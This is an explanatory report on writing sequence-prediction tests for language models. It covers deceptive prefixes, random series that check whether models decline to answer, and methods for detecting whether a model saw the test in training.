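|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | | 23 bits |
| 7 | Each term equals the one two places back | 20 bits | 27 bits |
| 8 to 16 | None | | 29 to 55 bits |
| 17 | Each term equals the one seven places back | 48 bits | 57 bits |

Given seven terms, the program returns the false rule, which has order 2 and so needs 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 terms. The eighth term contradicts that rule. The program then finds no rule until it has 17 terms, and from that point on it returns the true one.

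If a question showed only the first seven terms, the defensible answer would be 1, even though the sequence continues with 0. Scoring 0 as correct would penalise models for making the better inference. Showing 17 terms fixes this, but asking for only the next term would still be a mistake, because the true rule continues with 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and simple alternation with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The two do not differ until the fifth new term.

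Longer blocks of the same type give harder questions. For an odd period p of at least 7, the false rule appears at 7 terms and fails at p + 1, and the true rule replaces it at 2p + 3. For example, a block of 11 terms needs a prefix of 25 terms.

Deceptive prefixes also arise by chance. In a sample of 440 random repeating sequences of 0s and 1s, the program had to abandon a rule in 21.8% of cases. The rate rose from zero for periods of 4 or less to 45% for a period of 12. Under a stricter version of the code, the overall rate fell to 14.3%. Among the well-known sequences, the cubes and the square pyramidal numbers caused a change of rule under the original code, while two different sequences did under the stricter one. Whether a prefix counts as deceptive therefore depends partly on the code, as simplicity does.

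### Recurrences that fit early and then fail

In the repeating examples the program eventually finds a true rule. With sequences from the OEIS it often doesn't. In a run on 20,000 of them, Ganeshan found 1,887 for which some recurrence fitted an early prefix but none fitted the first 30 terms. Perhaps these sequences had longer recurrences and 30 terms were too few to identify them. To find out, he ran the program again on every term in the database:

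| Result with all available terms | Sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program found a recurrence | 29 | 1.54% |
| No recurrence, with at least 40 terms | 1,698 | 89.98% |
| No recurrence, with fewer than 40 terms | 160 | 8.48% |

Very few of the failures happened because a sequence had too few terms. The paper's abstract describes the 89.98% as a share of all the sequences that fitted a recurrence on some prefix. That description is too broad, because the figure excludes another 2,780 sequences whose recurrence still fitted at 30 terms. When those are included, about 36% of the sequences fitted a recurrence early and later had none, despite having at least 40 terms.

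That is still high enough to matter for questions taken from the OEIS. A short prefix may fit a simple recurrence unrelated to the sequence, and a model that finds it would lose credit despite giving a sensible answer. Running a program like Ganeshan's on each prefix before the test would catch many of these cases.

Ganeshan also suggests using such sequences to test whether a model can decline to answer. They are not ideal for this, because a sequence without a recurrence can still have a rule. The primes are one example, and every OEIS entry describes its sequence in some way. A model could use that description to give the correct next term, so "no rule" would be wrong as the expected answer. Randomly generated numbers are a better choice.

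### Questions without a rule

If every question in a test has a rule, a model loses nothing by guessing when it can't find one. The score then doesn't measure whether the model can detect when it has failed to find a rule. This matters because someone with new measurements usually doesn't know whether they follow a pattern.

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested this with 724 series. Some were arithmetic, geometric or quadratic, some were these same types with one term off by 1, and 200 were random (100 of them always increasing). The researchers gave five terms of each series to five models available in spring 2025 and asked each model to explain the series' regularity in one sentence. OpenAI's o3 graded the explanations. For a random series, an explanation was acceptable if it gave a rule consistent with the terms or described the series as random.

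Every model explained all the arithmetic series correctly, but they did badly on the 100 random series without the increasing condition. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that said the model could answer that a series was random:

| Model | Success on random series, original prompt | Success when the prompt allowed "random" |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
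| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 78.0% |

Ishikawa and colleagues take this as evidence that language models tend to see order where there is none. The large effect of the prompt suggests a more limited conclusion for most of the models. The original prompt asked for "the regularity", which implied that there was one, and four of the five models did far better when the prompt allowed them to disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, so the wording was not its only problem. o3, which was also the judge, rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations under the original prompt, so it could apparently recognise many of its false patterns when asked to check them.

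Models correctly explained an average of only 42% of the series that were arithmetic except for one wrong term, and 54% when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer. For example, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as rising by eight each time, although the last step is seven.

The study has two weaknesses that a new test could avoid. The judge was imperfect, which is hard to prevent when the answers are explanations instead of numbers. Five terms are also too few to ensure that a random series has no reasonable rule. In the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 correctly identified that the terms in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24.

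A longer prefix solves the second problem. Fewer than 2⁴⁰ rules are shorter than 40 bits, and each produces one list of a given length. There are 99⁵, or about 2³³, lists of five numbers from 1 to 99, so these rules could in principle produce all of them. But there are about 2⁹⁹ lists of 15 such numbers, so the chance that a random one follows any of these rules is less than 2⁴⁰ / 2⁹⁹, or one in 2⁵⁹. The correct answer to a question that uses a random list of 15 is that the terms have no rule much shorter than the list itself.

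Suppose two models can each find the rule in 60 of 80 ordinary questions. One guesses wrongly on the rest and the other declines to answer them, so both score 75%. If the test adds 20 random series and gives a mark for declining each one, the guesser scores 60 out of 100 and the other model scores 80. A model that declined every question would score 20, so evaluators should also report how often each model declines when there is a rule to find.

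Every question should offer the option to decline, in the same words. The three models Ganeshan tested with this option mostly used it when the program had found no lasting recurrence. Random sequences should also look like the ones with rules. If all the sequences with rules grow quickly and the random ones stay below 100, a model can tell them apart without looking for a rule.

### A procedure for writing the questions

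These steps use one small family as an example, in which each term is a fixed whole-number combination of the three terms before it.

1. Choose the family of rules and decide whether to describe it in the prompt. With the description, the question has a single correct answer that anyone can prove. Without it, the test is closer to real discovery, but the answer key relies on an argument about simplicity. For most tests the description is worth including, because it prevents disputes and the model still has to find the coefficients.

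2. Set the prefix length by the most demanding rule in the family. Here r = 3 and d = 0, so the bound is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 terms. Use the same length for every question, or the length will give away the order of the rule. The 15 terms that d'Ascoli and colleagues showed in their shorter test would be enough for constant-coefficient recurrences up to order 6.

3. Generate a sequence and compare the cost of the rule with the cost of the list. The rule a(n) = 2a(n−1) − a(n−2) + 3a(n−3), starting from 1, 4, 2, gives 1, 4, 2, 3, 16, 35, 63, 139, 320. Under Ganeshan's code the rule costs 38 bits and the list 97, so the margin is comfortable. With only the first five terms, the list would cost 35 bits and be the cheaper description.

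4. Look for rivals. Run a solver on the prefix to find any simpler recurrence, search for the terms in the OEIS, and ask a language model to suggest other rules. If a rival of similar cost gives different terms, lengthen the prefix or drop the question.

5. Ask for enough new terms to separate the intended rule from any simpler pattern that fits part of the prefix. In the example, the next three terms are 690, 1,477 and 3,224. For the repeating block of seven, at least five are necessary.

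6. Add some deceptive sequences, with prefixes long enough to reveal the true rule, and some random series of at least 15 terms. Report the results for each group separately, since an average could hide a model that never declines.

7. Fix the accepted answers before running any model. If two natural rules still conflict and the question is too useful to drop, accept both answers, or weight the rules by their length and score the model's probabilities against the mixture. If a model later gives an unexpected answer with a rule as short as the intended one, remove the question for every model. Giving credit only to the model that raised the problem would be unfair to others that may have had the same rule in mind.

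## Checking whether a model has already seen the test

A model can answer a well-written question without solving it if the answer was in its training data. Outsiders can rarely rule this out, because most developers don't publish that data and every available check misses some kinds of leakage. The checks are still worth running, because several need only a few hundred questions and some have produced very strong evidence about particular models and tests.

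### How a test reaches a model

A model can see a test most directly when its training data contains a verbatim copy. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that these include GitHub repositories with benchmark problems and their official solutions.

A model may have seen the test questions in reworded form. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, note that people reword test questions in online discussions, and that a developer who wants a higher score could have a model reword the whole test and then train on the reworded version. Reworded questions can also enter the training data by accident when developers train one model on problems written by another. If the model writing the problems has seen MATH, some of its new problems may be MATH problems with the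 names changed.

A test can also leak through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and the software rewards attempts that reach the correct answer. If the practice problems overlap with the test, the model practises on test questions, even if no written solution appears in its data. Developers can leak a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) counts this as contamination too.

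Finally, a model with web access may look up the answer during the test. Checking its training won't reveal this, so the evaluator has to turn search off or read the logs.

Training on the official training questions of GSM8K and MATH is not leakage, since those questions were released for that purpose. They are useful for testing the checks, because some developers have confirmed training on them.

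### Experiments that plant the test

Two studies from January 2026 added test questions to training data on purpose, so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems to the training data. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. They fell to 0.04% or less when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, which showed that the models had memorised the text and learned essentially no mathematics from it.

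These amounts are very large. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest. A hundred copies therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest's. A commercial model's training data is unlikely to contain one test in anything like that proportion. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 probably doesn't apply to commercial models.

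Even one copy of the test in the training data changed the models' probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to their results to estimate how well a model that had never seen the test could predict its solutions with unlimited computing power. Nearly all the models that had seen the test once did better than that estimate, though it relies on a long extrapolation from small models. Still, leakage that barely affected the scores did change the probabilities, so a check that uses probabilities may find leakage too slight to matter for the score.

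Random sampling also disrupted memorised solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly exposed ones. The drop was largest for long solutions. If a model reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

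In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) used a smaller dose of test data and larger models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, this training included five copies of the GSM8K test early on, and for the other it included none. They tracked the progress of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the exposed version scored higher at first, but the gap had almost disappeared by the end.

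The exposed version's lead returned when the researchers trained both versions further on GSM8K's official training questions, which contain no test items. The lead was more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case and as large as 4. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the lead grew only on GSM8K. After reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, so part of the gain may have been a real improvement. In larger models, the lead became more specific to GSM8K after fine-tuning and less specific to it after reinforcement learning.

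These gaps are small for a test of 1,319 questions. If two models each score about 60%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.7 points, so most of the individual results could be chance, though the repeated pattern is more convincing. The starting models may also have been trained on some of GSM8K already, since there is good evidence that Qwen2.5 models were trained on other popular tests. If so, five more copies would make less difference, and the experiment would underestimate the effect.

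Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the planted copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's training questions improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but worsened them in models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot what they had memorised. These results don't contradict the other study, which used a low dose and measured accuracy instead of probabilities. Together, the studies suggest that evaluators should check the finished model, because a result from an earlier stage of training can overstate or understate the effect of contamination.

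### Searching for the text

Someone with access to the training data can look for the test questions directly, usually by searching for long runs of words that appear in both. Dalton's search for sums in the training data of Olmo 3 was a check of this kind. Word matching will miss paraphrases. Software that compares passages by meaning can find some of them, but it also returns problems that are merely similar, so a person has to check the matches. The search should include the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the web text.

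Without the training data, an evaluator can give the model the first part of a problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues did this with several tests. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
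| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the start of the question, cut off before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest and answered correctly (7), while Llama made up a different question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model.

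This is about the clearest evidence of leakage available without the training data, because a model is very unlikely to guess 40% of a problem word for word. The newer tests serve as a control and also show that problems should not be cut too close to the end. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 exactly and Llama completed 3. AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess.

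Leakage of this kind had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which seemed to show that training worked even without correct feedback. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama. Much of the gain came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its initial score. They attribute the rest mainly to memorised solutions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. However, the arithmetic problems also used a graded reward instead of one for right or wrong answers only, so the two tests aren't perfectly comparable.

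Completion works poorly when the wording has changed. Lan and colleagues tried it on GSM8K training questions that Qwen2.5-Math's developers had used, giving the model 40% of each question and 16 attempts. At least one attempt reached the right answer for 39.8% of the original questions, but for only 17.6% after rewording. Chat products may also respond to the fragment instead of continuing it. Failure to complete a problem is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it.

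### Using the model's probabilities

Some checks look at whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test. One of them, DPCC, compares each original question with slightly altered copies, and reports leakage if the model assigns the original a clearly higher probability for more than 85% of questions. Lan and colleagues tried it on two models whose developers had confirmed training on the questions in MATH and GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math, the share was 73% on MATH and 42% on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-Math, it was 37% on MATH and 5% on GSM8K. DPCC therefore missed all four known cases, and rewording the questions lowered the shares further.

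Another check, CoDeC, places other questions from the same test in the prompt. These examples normally help a model to predict the next question, because they show its style. If the model already knows the question by heart, they tend to get in the way. The CoDeC score is the share of questions that become less probable when the examples are present. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used it to audit four small models, with the older Pythia-1.4B as a reference:

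| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8% | 78.1% |

Pythia's training data is older than either benchmark, yet the model scores 14.9% on the check for MATH. Either the check gives some false alarms or Pythia's training data included some of the competition problems that were later collected into MATH. In both cases, the percentages don't measure the share of the test that leaked. They are useful for comparing a model with a reference model, preferably one of similar size and ability.

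### Cutting off the reasoning

Long reasoning makes leakage harder to detect, because a strong model can solve questions whether or not it has seen them. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math got 95.8% of its GSM8K training questions right and 96.2% of new versions with different wording and numbers, so a reader could not tell from the scores that it had trained on the originals.

Lan and colleagues therefore make the model answer immediately. With an open model, they write the beginning of the response, up to the final answer. With a closed model, they instruct it to give only the answer. A model that has learned to associate the question with its answer should still do fairly well on the original and worse on a version with new numbers. One original question asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch (160). The new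 version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch (270).

These are some of the scores without reasoning:

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training set | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
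| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | | 22.2% |

GSM1k is a set of problems in the style of GSM8K, published after both models' training cutoffs. The new versions of its questions were about as hard as the originals, so the gaps in the first three rows probably come from training rather than harder numbers. More than half of each gap remained after rewording. In the much smaller models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, the gap disappeared when the wording changed, so larger models evidently retain more than the exact text.

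The study converts each gap into a score called Contamination Confidence. It starts from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had leaked. If p is below about 0.37, the score is B / (B + 1), where B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p). If p is larger, the score is 0.5, which means no evidence of leakage. For example, a p-value of 0.05 gives a B of about 2.5 and a score of 0.71. The name is a little misleading, because the score is an upper limit. For someone who initially thought leakage was as likely as not, a score of 0.71 means that the probability of leakage is at most 71%.

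Checking whether a model has seen a test takes fewer questions when the tester can read the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Lan and colleagues deliberately trained a model on reworded olympiad problems. They needed 50 to 100 questions to detect this when they could read those probabilities, and 200 to 500 when they had only the text of the model's answers.

A check that uses only the model's text output can miss even a well-documented case. On the actual MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-Math answered 34.0% of the original questions correctly without reasoning and 32.4% of the altered ones, a difference of eight questions, which gives a score of only 0.52. Using the model's probabilities gave a score above 0.998. The model that completed more than half of the truncated problems word for word is closely related to this one.

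This matters when interpreting the results for closed models, where only text was available. GPT-4o scored above 0.85 on both GSM8K and MATH-500, which is fairly strong evidence of leakage. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.5, but this is only weak evidence of no leakage, since the same method missed leakage in Qwen2.5-Math. Lan and colleagues make no claim about what GPT-5.1 trained on. The method also fails with any model that always reasons before answering.

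### What a lower score on altered problems means

Many researchers compare a model's ordinary scores on original and altered problems, without truncating the problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. They offered leakage as one explanation, and also suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

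A lower score can also mean that the new questions are harder. The answer to the earlier question about a teacher's pencils is 5 × 12 − 2 × 23 = 14. A version with 8 boxes of 45 pencils, and 7 for each of 38 pupils, needs the same method, but 8 × 45 − 7 × 38 = 94 is harder to work out. A model that is weak at arithmetic may therefore solve the original and fail the new version, even if it had not seen the original before.

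Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic's questions were larger on average than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms, which gives 3.4 for the first pencil question and 5.0 for the second. They then retested 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others.

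Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in score. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write Python code to do the arithmetic. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. The drop in scores was therefore poor evidence of leakage in most of the models. These results don't rule out leakage, however, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small effect.

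*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses problems by giving the model the old answer and asking for one of the original numbers. For example, if a problem has boxes of 12 pencils and the answer is that 14 pencils are left, the reversed problem says that 14 are left and asks how many were in each box. Sometimes a model answers 14 instead of 12, which could be a sign that it remembers the original problem, though bad wording can have a similar effect.

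Zhao and colleagues produced the reversed GSM8K questions in two ways. In the first, a program added the old answer and the new question but left the old question in place, so the prompt contained two questions. Models gave the old answer 5.7% of the time. In the second, a language model rewrote the problem to read naturally, and the rate fell to 1.4%. Most of the apparent memorisation in the first version therefore came from confusing prompts.

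With natural wording, models gave the old answer more often on older tests, at 2.9% on MATH-500, 1.1% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025. That fits with leakage, but the old answer also appears in the reversed question, so a model that misinterprets the question could copy it from there. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive. Reversal also changed the difficulty unpredictably. On AIME 2025, Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 16.4% to 43.6%, while the score of DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell from 41.8% to 28.9%.

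The best control is a model of similar ability that can't have seen the original test. If the altered questions are harder, its score should fall too:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Clean model | 84% | 75% | 9 points |

In this invented example, about 9 points of the drop come from harder questions and at most about 3 from leakage. An evaluator without a clean model can alter a newer test in the same way, as Lan and colleagues did with GSM1k, or ask people to compare the two versions. Lan and colleagues' raters judged the two versions equally difficult in 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs.

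Some alterations change the task so much that no control is likely to help. Senatorov and colleagues made a version of GSM8K that redefines the four arithmetic operations in every question, so that "a + b" might mean 2a + b. This makes memorised answers useless and works well as a new test, but a low score on it gives no evidence about whether the original leaked.

### Contests held after the cutoff

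New competitions avoid many of these difficulties because their questions didn't exist when the developers collected the training data. MathArena tests models on each contest within hours or days after it ends. By late 2025 it had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. It flags any model released after a contest, since the model's training data may include the problems.

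Balunovic and colleagues also checked whether models had already seen AIME 2024 by comparing their scores on it with their scores on the newer AIME 2025. They used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. For example, if 70% on the 2025 exam and 73% on the 2024 exam put a person at the same rank among contestants, a model that scored 70% on the 2025 exam should score about 73% on the 2024 exam. A score of 88% would be 15 points above the expected level. Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the expected level on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition whose problems are probably rarer in training data.

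The method assumes that if one year's problems are harder for people, they are harder for models by the same amount. A gap of 10 points is only three problems, and all the models were tested on the same problems, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Leakage is much more likely given the completion results, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the AIME 2024 problems when given the first 60% of each, but none of those from 2025.

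A new contest can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found that eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem were already online in similar form. Most of these problems were easy, and they did not affect the overall results.

A new test is clean only for models with training cutoffs before its release. AIME 2026, held in February, is a clean test for Claude Fable 5 but not for Claude Fable 5.1. The leading models now get almost everything right on AIME, so they would score about the same whether or not the problems had leaked.

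### Freshly generated problems

Evaluators can write programs to generate other kinds of problem, as they do for arithmetic. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 tasks, from sorting lists and continuing number sequences to solving Sudoku puzzles. Separate software finds every valid solution to each problem, so a model gets credit for any of them. The paper reports that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² problems, the chance that it had seen a particular one would be below 1 in 1,000.

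That argument counts combinations of settings and random seeds, but different seeds can produce the same problem. One task is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another, with n from 4 to 12. Unless the program also fixes some queens in advance, there are only nine different problems. In other tasks, most of the variety comes from changing labels. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, has the same solution however the pegs are lettered. Test writers should count the problems that differ in substance and remove duplicates before the test.

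A more serious objection is that developers can train a model on the types of problem that BeyondBench generates. The program is public, so anyone can use it to produce millions of practice questions. Srivastava and colleagues reply that their design only prevents models from memorising particular problems, and that learning a general method is real learning.

In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 700 generated problems and improved on 300 unseen problems from the same generator. It did better on these than the best of 16 attempts per problem by the model before training. The model had become better at long calculations, but the experiment doesn't show that it had become better at mathematics in general.

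A model that has practised on a million sequences generated by recurrences of order 3 may be excellent at predicting them but no better at predicting sequences with other patterns. The evaluator can test for this by keeping some types of problem out of the published generator and reporting scores on them separately. If a model scores 90% on the public types and 55% on the private ones, while models that didn't train on the generator score about the same on both, the gap is probably due to practice on the generator.

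### Which checks to run

The right checks depend mostly on what the evaluator can see:

| Access | What to run | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A search of all training stages for shared wording, then for similar meaning | Scores on questions with and without a match |
| Probabilities, but no training data | Completion from the first 60% or less, and the probability of the correct answer without reasoning, on at least 100 questions | A newer test of the same kind, and versions with new numbers |
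| Text only | Completion, if the model will continue a fragment, and answers without reasoning on at least 500 questions | The same, plus scores on contests held after the cutoff |

Evaluators with more access should also run the checks lower in the table, because a search of the training data can miss a paraphrase. All evaluators should turn off web search or log what the model looks up.

Completion is a good first test because it is easy to run and a positive result has few other plausible explanations. If a model can exactly complete many problems from their first 60%, but not those in a newer test, the evaluator can stop there and choose another benchmark. Otherwise, the next step is to cut off the model's reasoning and compare its scores on the original questions with its scores on versions that have new numbers. Ordinary scores on altered problems should come last, and only with a control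 for difficulty.

A report of a negative result should state the check's limits, as in "We found no difference between original and altered versions of 500 questions, using text output only." Shortening this to "the model has not seen the test" would be wrong, because a similar check missed contamination in Qwen2.5-Math.

Even when test questions appear in the training data, they may raise the score only slightly. Suppose a search finds 40 of 500 questions in the training data, and the model gets 38 of those 40 right (95%) and 368 of the other 460 (80%). Its overall score is 81.2%, so leaving out the matched questions lowers it by 1.2 points. The evaluator should report both scores and check whether the 40 questions were easier to begin with. If most of the test questions match, too few remain to give a reliable score, and the evaluator needs a new test.

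## Keeping known and near-duplicate sequences out of the test

Searching training data for matching text works less well for number sequences than for word problems, because one rule can produce many lists that have no text in common. A search can also miss the same terms in a different format. The OEIS's longer tables put each term on its own line after its index, so a search for "1, 3, 6, 10" would miss the triangular numbers, which appear there as "1 1", "2 3", "3 6" and "4 10".

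### Disguised sequences

The triangular numbers are the running totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Two simple changes hide them:

| Sequence | Terms | How to recover the original |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular numbers | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 | |
| Multiplied by 7, plus 4 | 11, 25, 46, 74, 109, 151, 200 | Subtract 4 and divide by 7 |
| Running totals, starting from 15 | 15, 36, 64, 100, 145, 200, 266 | Take differences: 21, 28, 36, 45, 55, 66 |

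A disguised sequence is a partial leak. A model that has learned the triangular numbers still has to undo either disguise, but it has less to work out than it would with a completely new rule. A question writer can also hide a sequence by starting it later, dropping every second term, or mixing it with another. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16 alternates triangular numbers with powers of two.

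Srivastava and colleagues also apply their argument about the number of possible problems to sequences. For primes, they put the probability that a model has trained on an identical sequence below 1 in 10³⁰, based on the number of ways to choose a set of primes from the 78,498 below one million. But if a question shows consecutive primes, the sequence can start at only about 78,000 places, all in a single list that a model may well have seen.

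Absence from the OEIS doesn't make a sequence new either. The OEIS gives the example of 1, 10, 36, 91, 190, 351, which was not in the database when someone submitted it. The OEIS's software still found a degree-4 polynomial for it. The terms are also the 1st, 4th, 8th, 13th, 19th and 26th triangular numbers, and the gaps between those positions are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

### Ganeshan's test of three language models

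Ganeshan tested how far language models depend on recognising a sequence, using 60 sequences that the description-length learner had sorted into three groups. For "clean" sequences, the learner found a recurrence and kept it. For "revising" sequences, it had to replace an earlier recurrence. For "wilderness" sequences, a recurrence fitted the opening terms but none fitted the whole list.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each received the first 20 terms of each sequence and had to predict the next three. The prompt also asked them to give a formula or say they had found none, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and say whether they recognised the sequence. Each model had one attempt per sequence at temperature 0. Twelve of the 180 calls failed, and Ganeshan left them out of the totals.

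These are the results for the clean sequences, where an answer counted as correct only if all three terms were right:

| Model | All | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12/17 (71%) | 8/10 (80%) | 4/7 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | 8/20 (40%) | 4/11 (36%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5/20 (25%) | 5/6 (83%) | 0/14 (0%) |

Llama's accuracy gap between recognised and unrecognised sequences is very unlikely to be due to chance. If recognition were unrelated to accuracy, all five correct answers would fall among the six recognised sequences in only about one of every 2,600 tests. For Claude, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 31% of the time. Recognising a sequence doesn't guarantee continuing it correctly, since GPT-4o gave wrong answers for seven of the eleven sequences it recognised and did slightly better on the ones it didn't.

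Ganeshan concludes that benchmarks built from the OEIS substantially measure memorisation, but the evidence is strong only for Llama, one of the three models. Even Llama's result may have another explanation, because famous sequences often have simple rules and the ones it recognised may also have been the easiest to work out. Separating the two explanations requires unfamiliar sequences with equally simple rules.

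Ganeshan had expected the models to be confidently wrong about wilderness sequences. Instead, confident errors, meaning wrong predictions with a confidence of 4 or 5, were more common on the clean ones:

| Model | Confident errors, clean | Confident errors, wilderness | Gave no formula, wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/17 (18%) | 2/17 (12%) | 11/17 (65%) |
| GPT-4o | 9/20 (45%) | 1/20 (5%) | 19/20 (95%) |
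| Llama 3.3 70B | 13/20 (65%) | 4/19 (21%) | 17/19 (89%) |

Ganeshan attributes the models' confidence on the clean sequences to recall. Llama's results don't fit this explanation. It got 15 clean sequences wrong and had reported recognising only one of them, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it reported not recognising. More likely, an obvious pattern made Llama confident even when it picked the wrong rule or made an arithmetic mistake.

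The study is small, with at most 20 clean sequences per model, and its three models are now well behind the best. There seems to be no published repeat with newer models. The study also relies on each model's own report of whether it recognised a sequence, and a model may report recognition when it has only just worked out the rule. A new test could ask for the sequence's name in a separate question after the prediction, and count only correct names as recognition.

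### Mirror images in training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what is in its training data, but they can still leak test answers into that data by splitting their dataset carelessly. Suppose the dataset consists of every ordered sum of two numbers, and a random 10% becomes the test. If 34 + 58 is in the test, there is a 90% chance that 58 + 34 is in the training data. A model that memorised the training sums and ignored the order of the numbers could therefore score about 90% without being able to add.

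The size of this leak depends on the split. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained small models on addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Half of the 9,409 ordered pairs went into training and half into the test. No test pair was an exact repeat, but about half had their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in training. The basic model scored 97% on the test. Memorising the training answers and swapping the order of the numbers would have given only about 50%, so the model had learned something more general.

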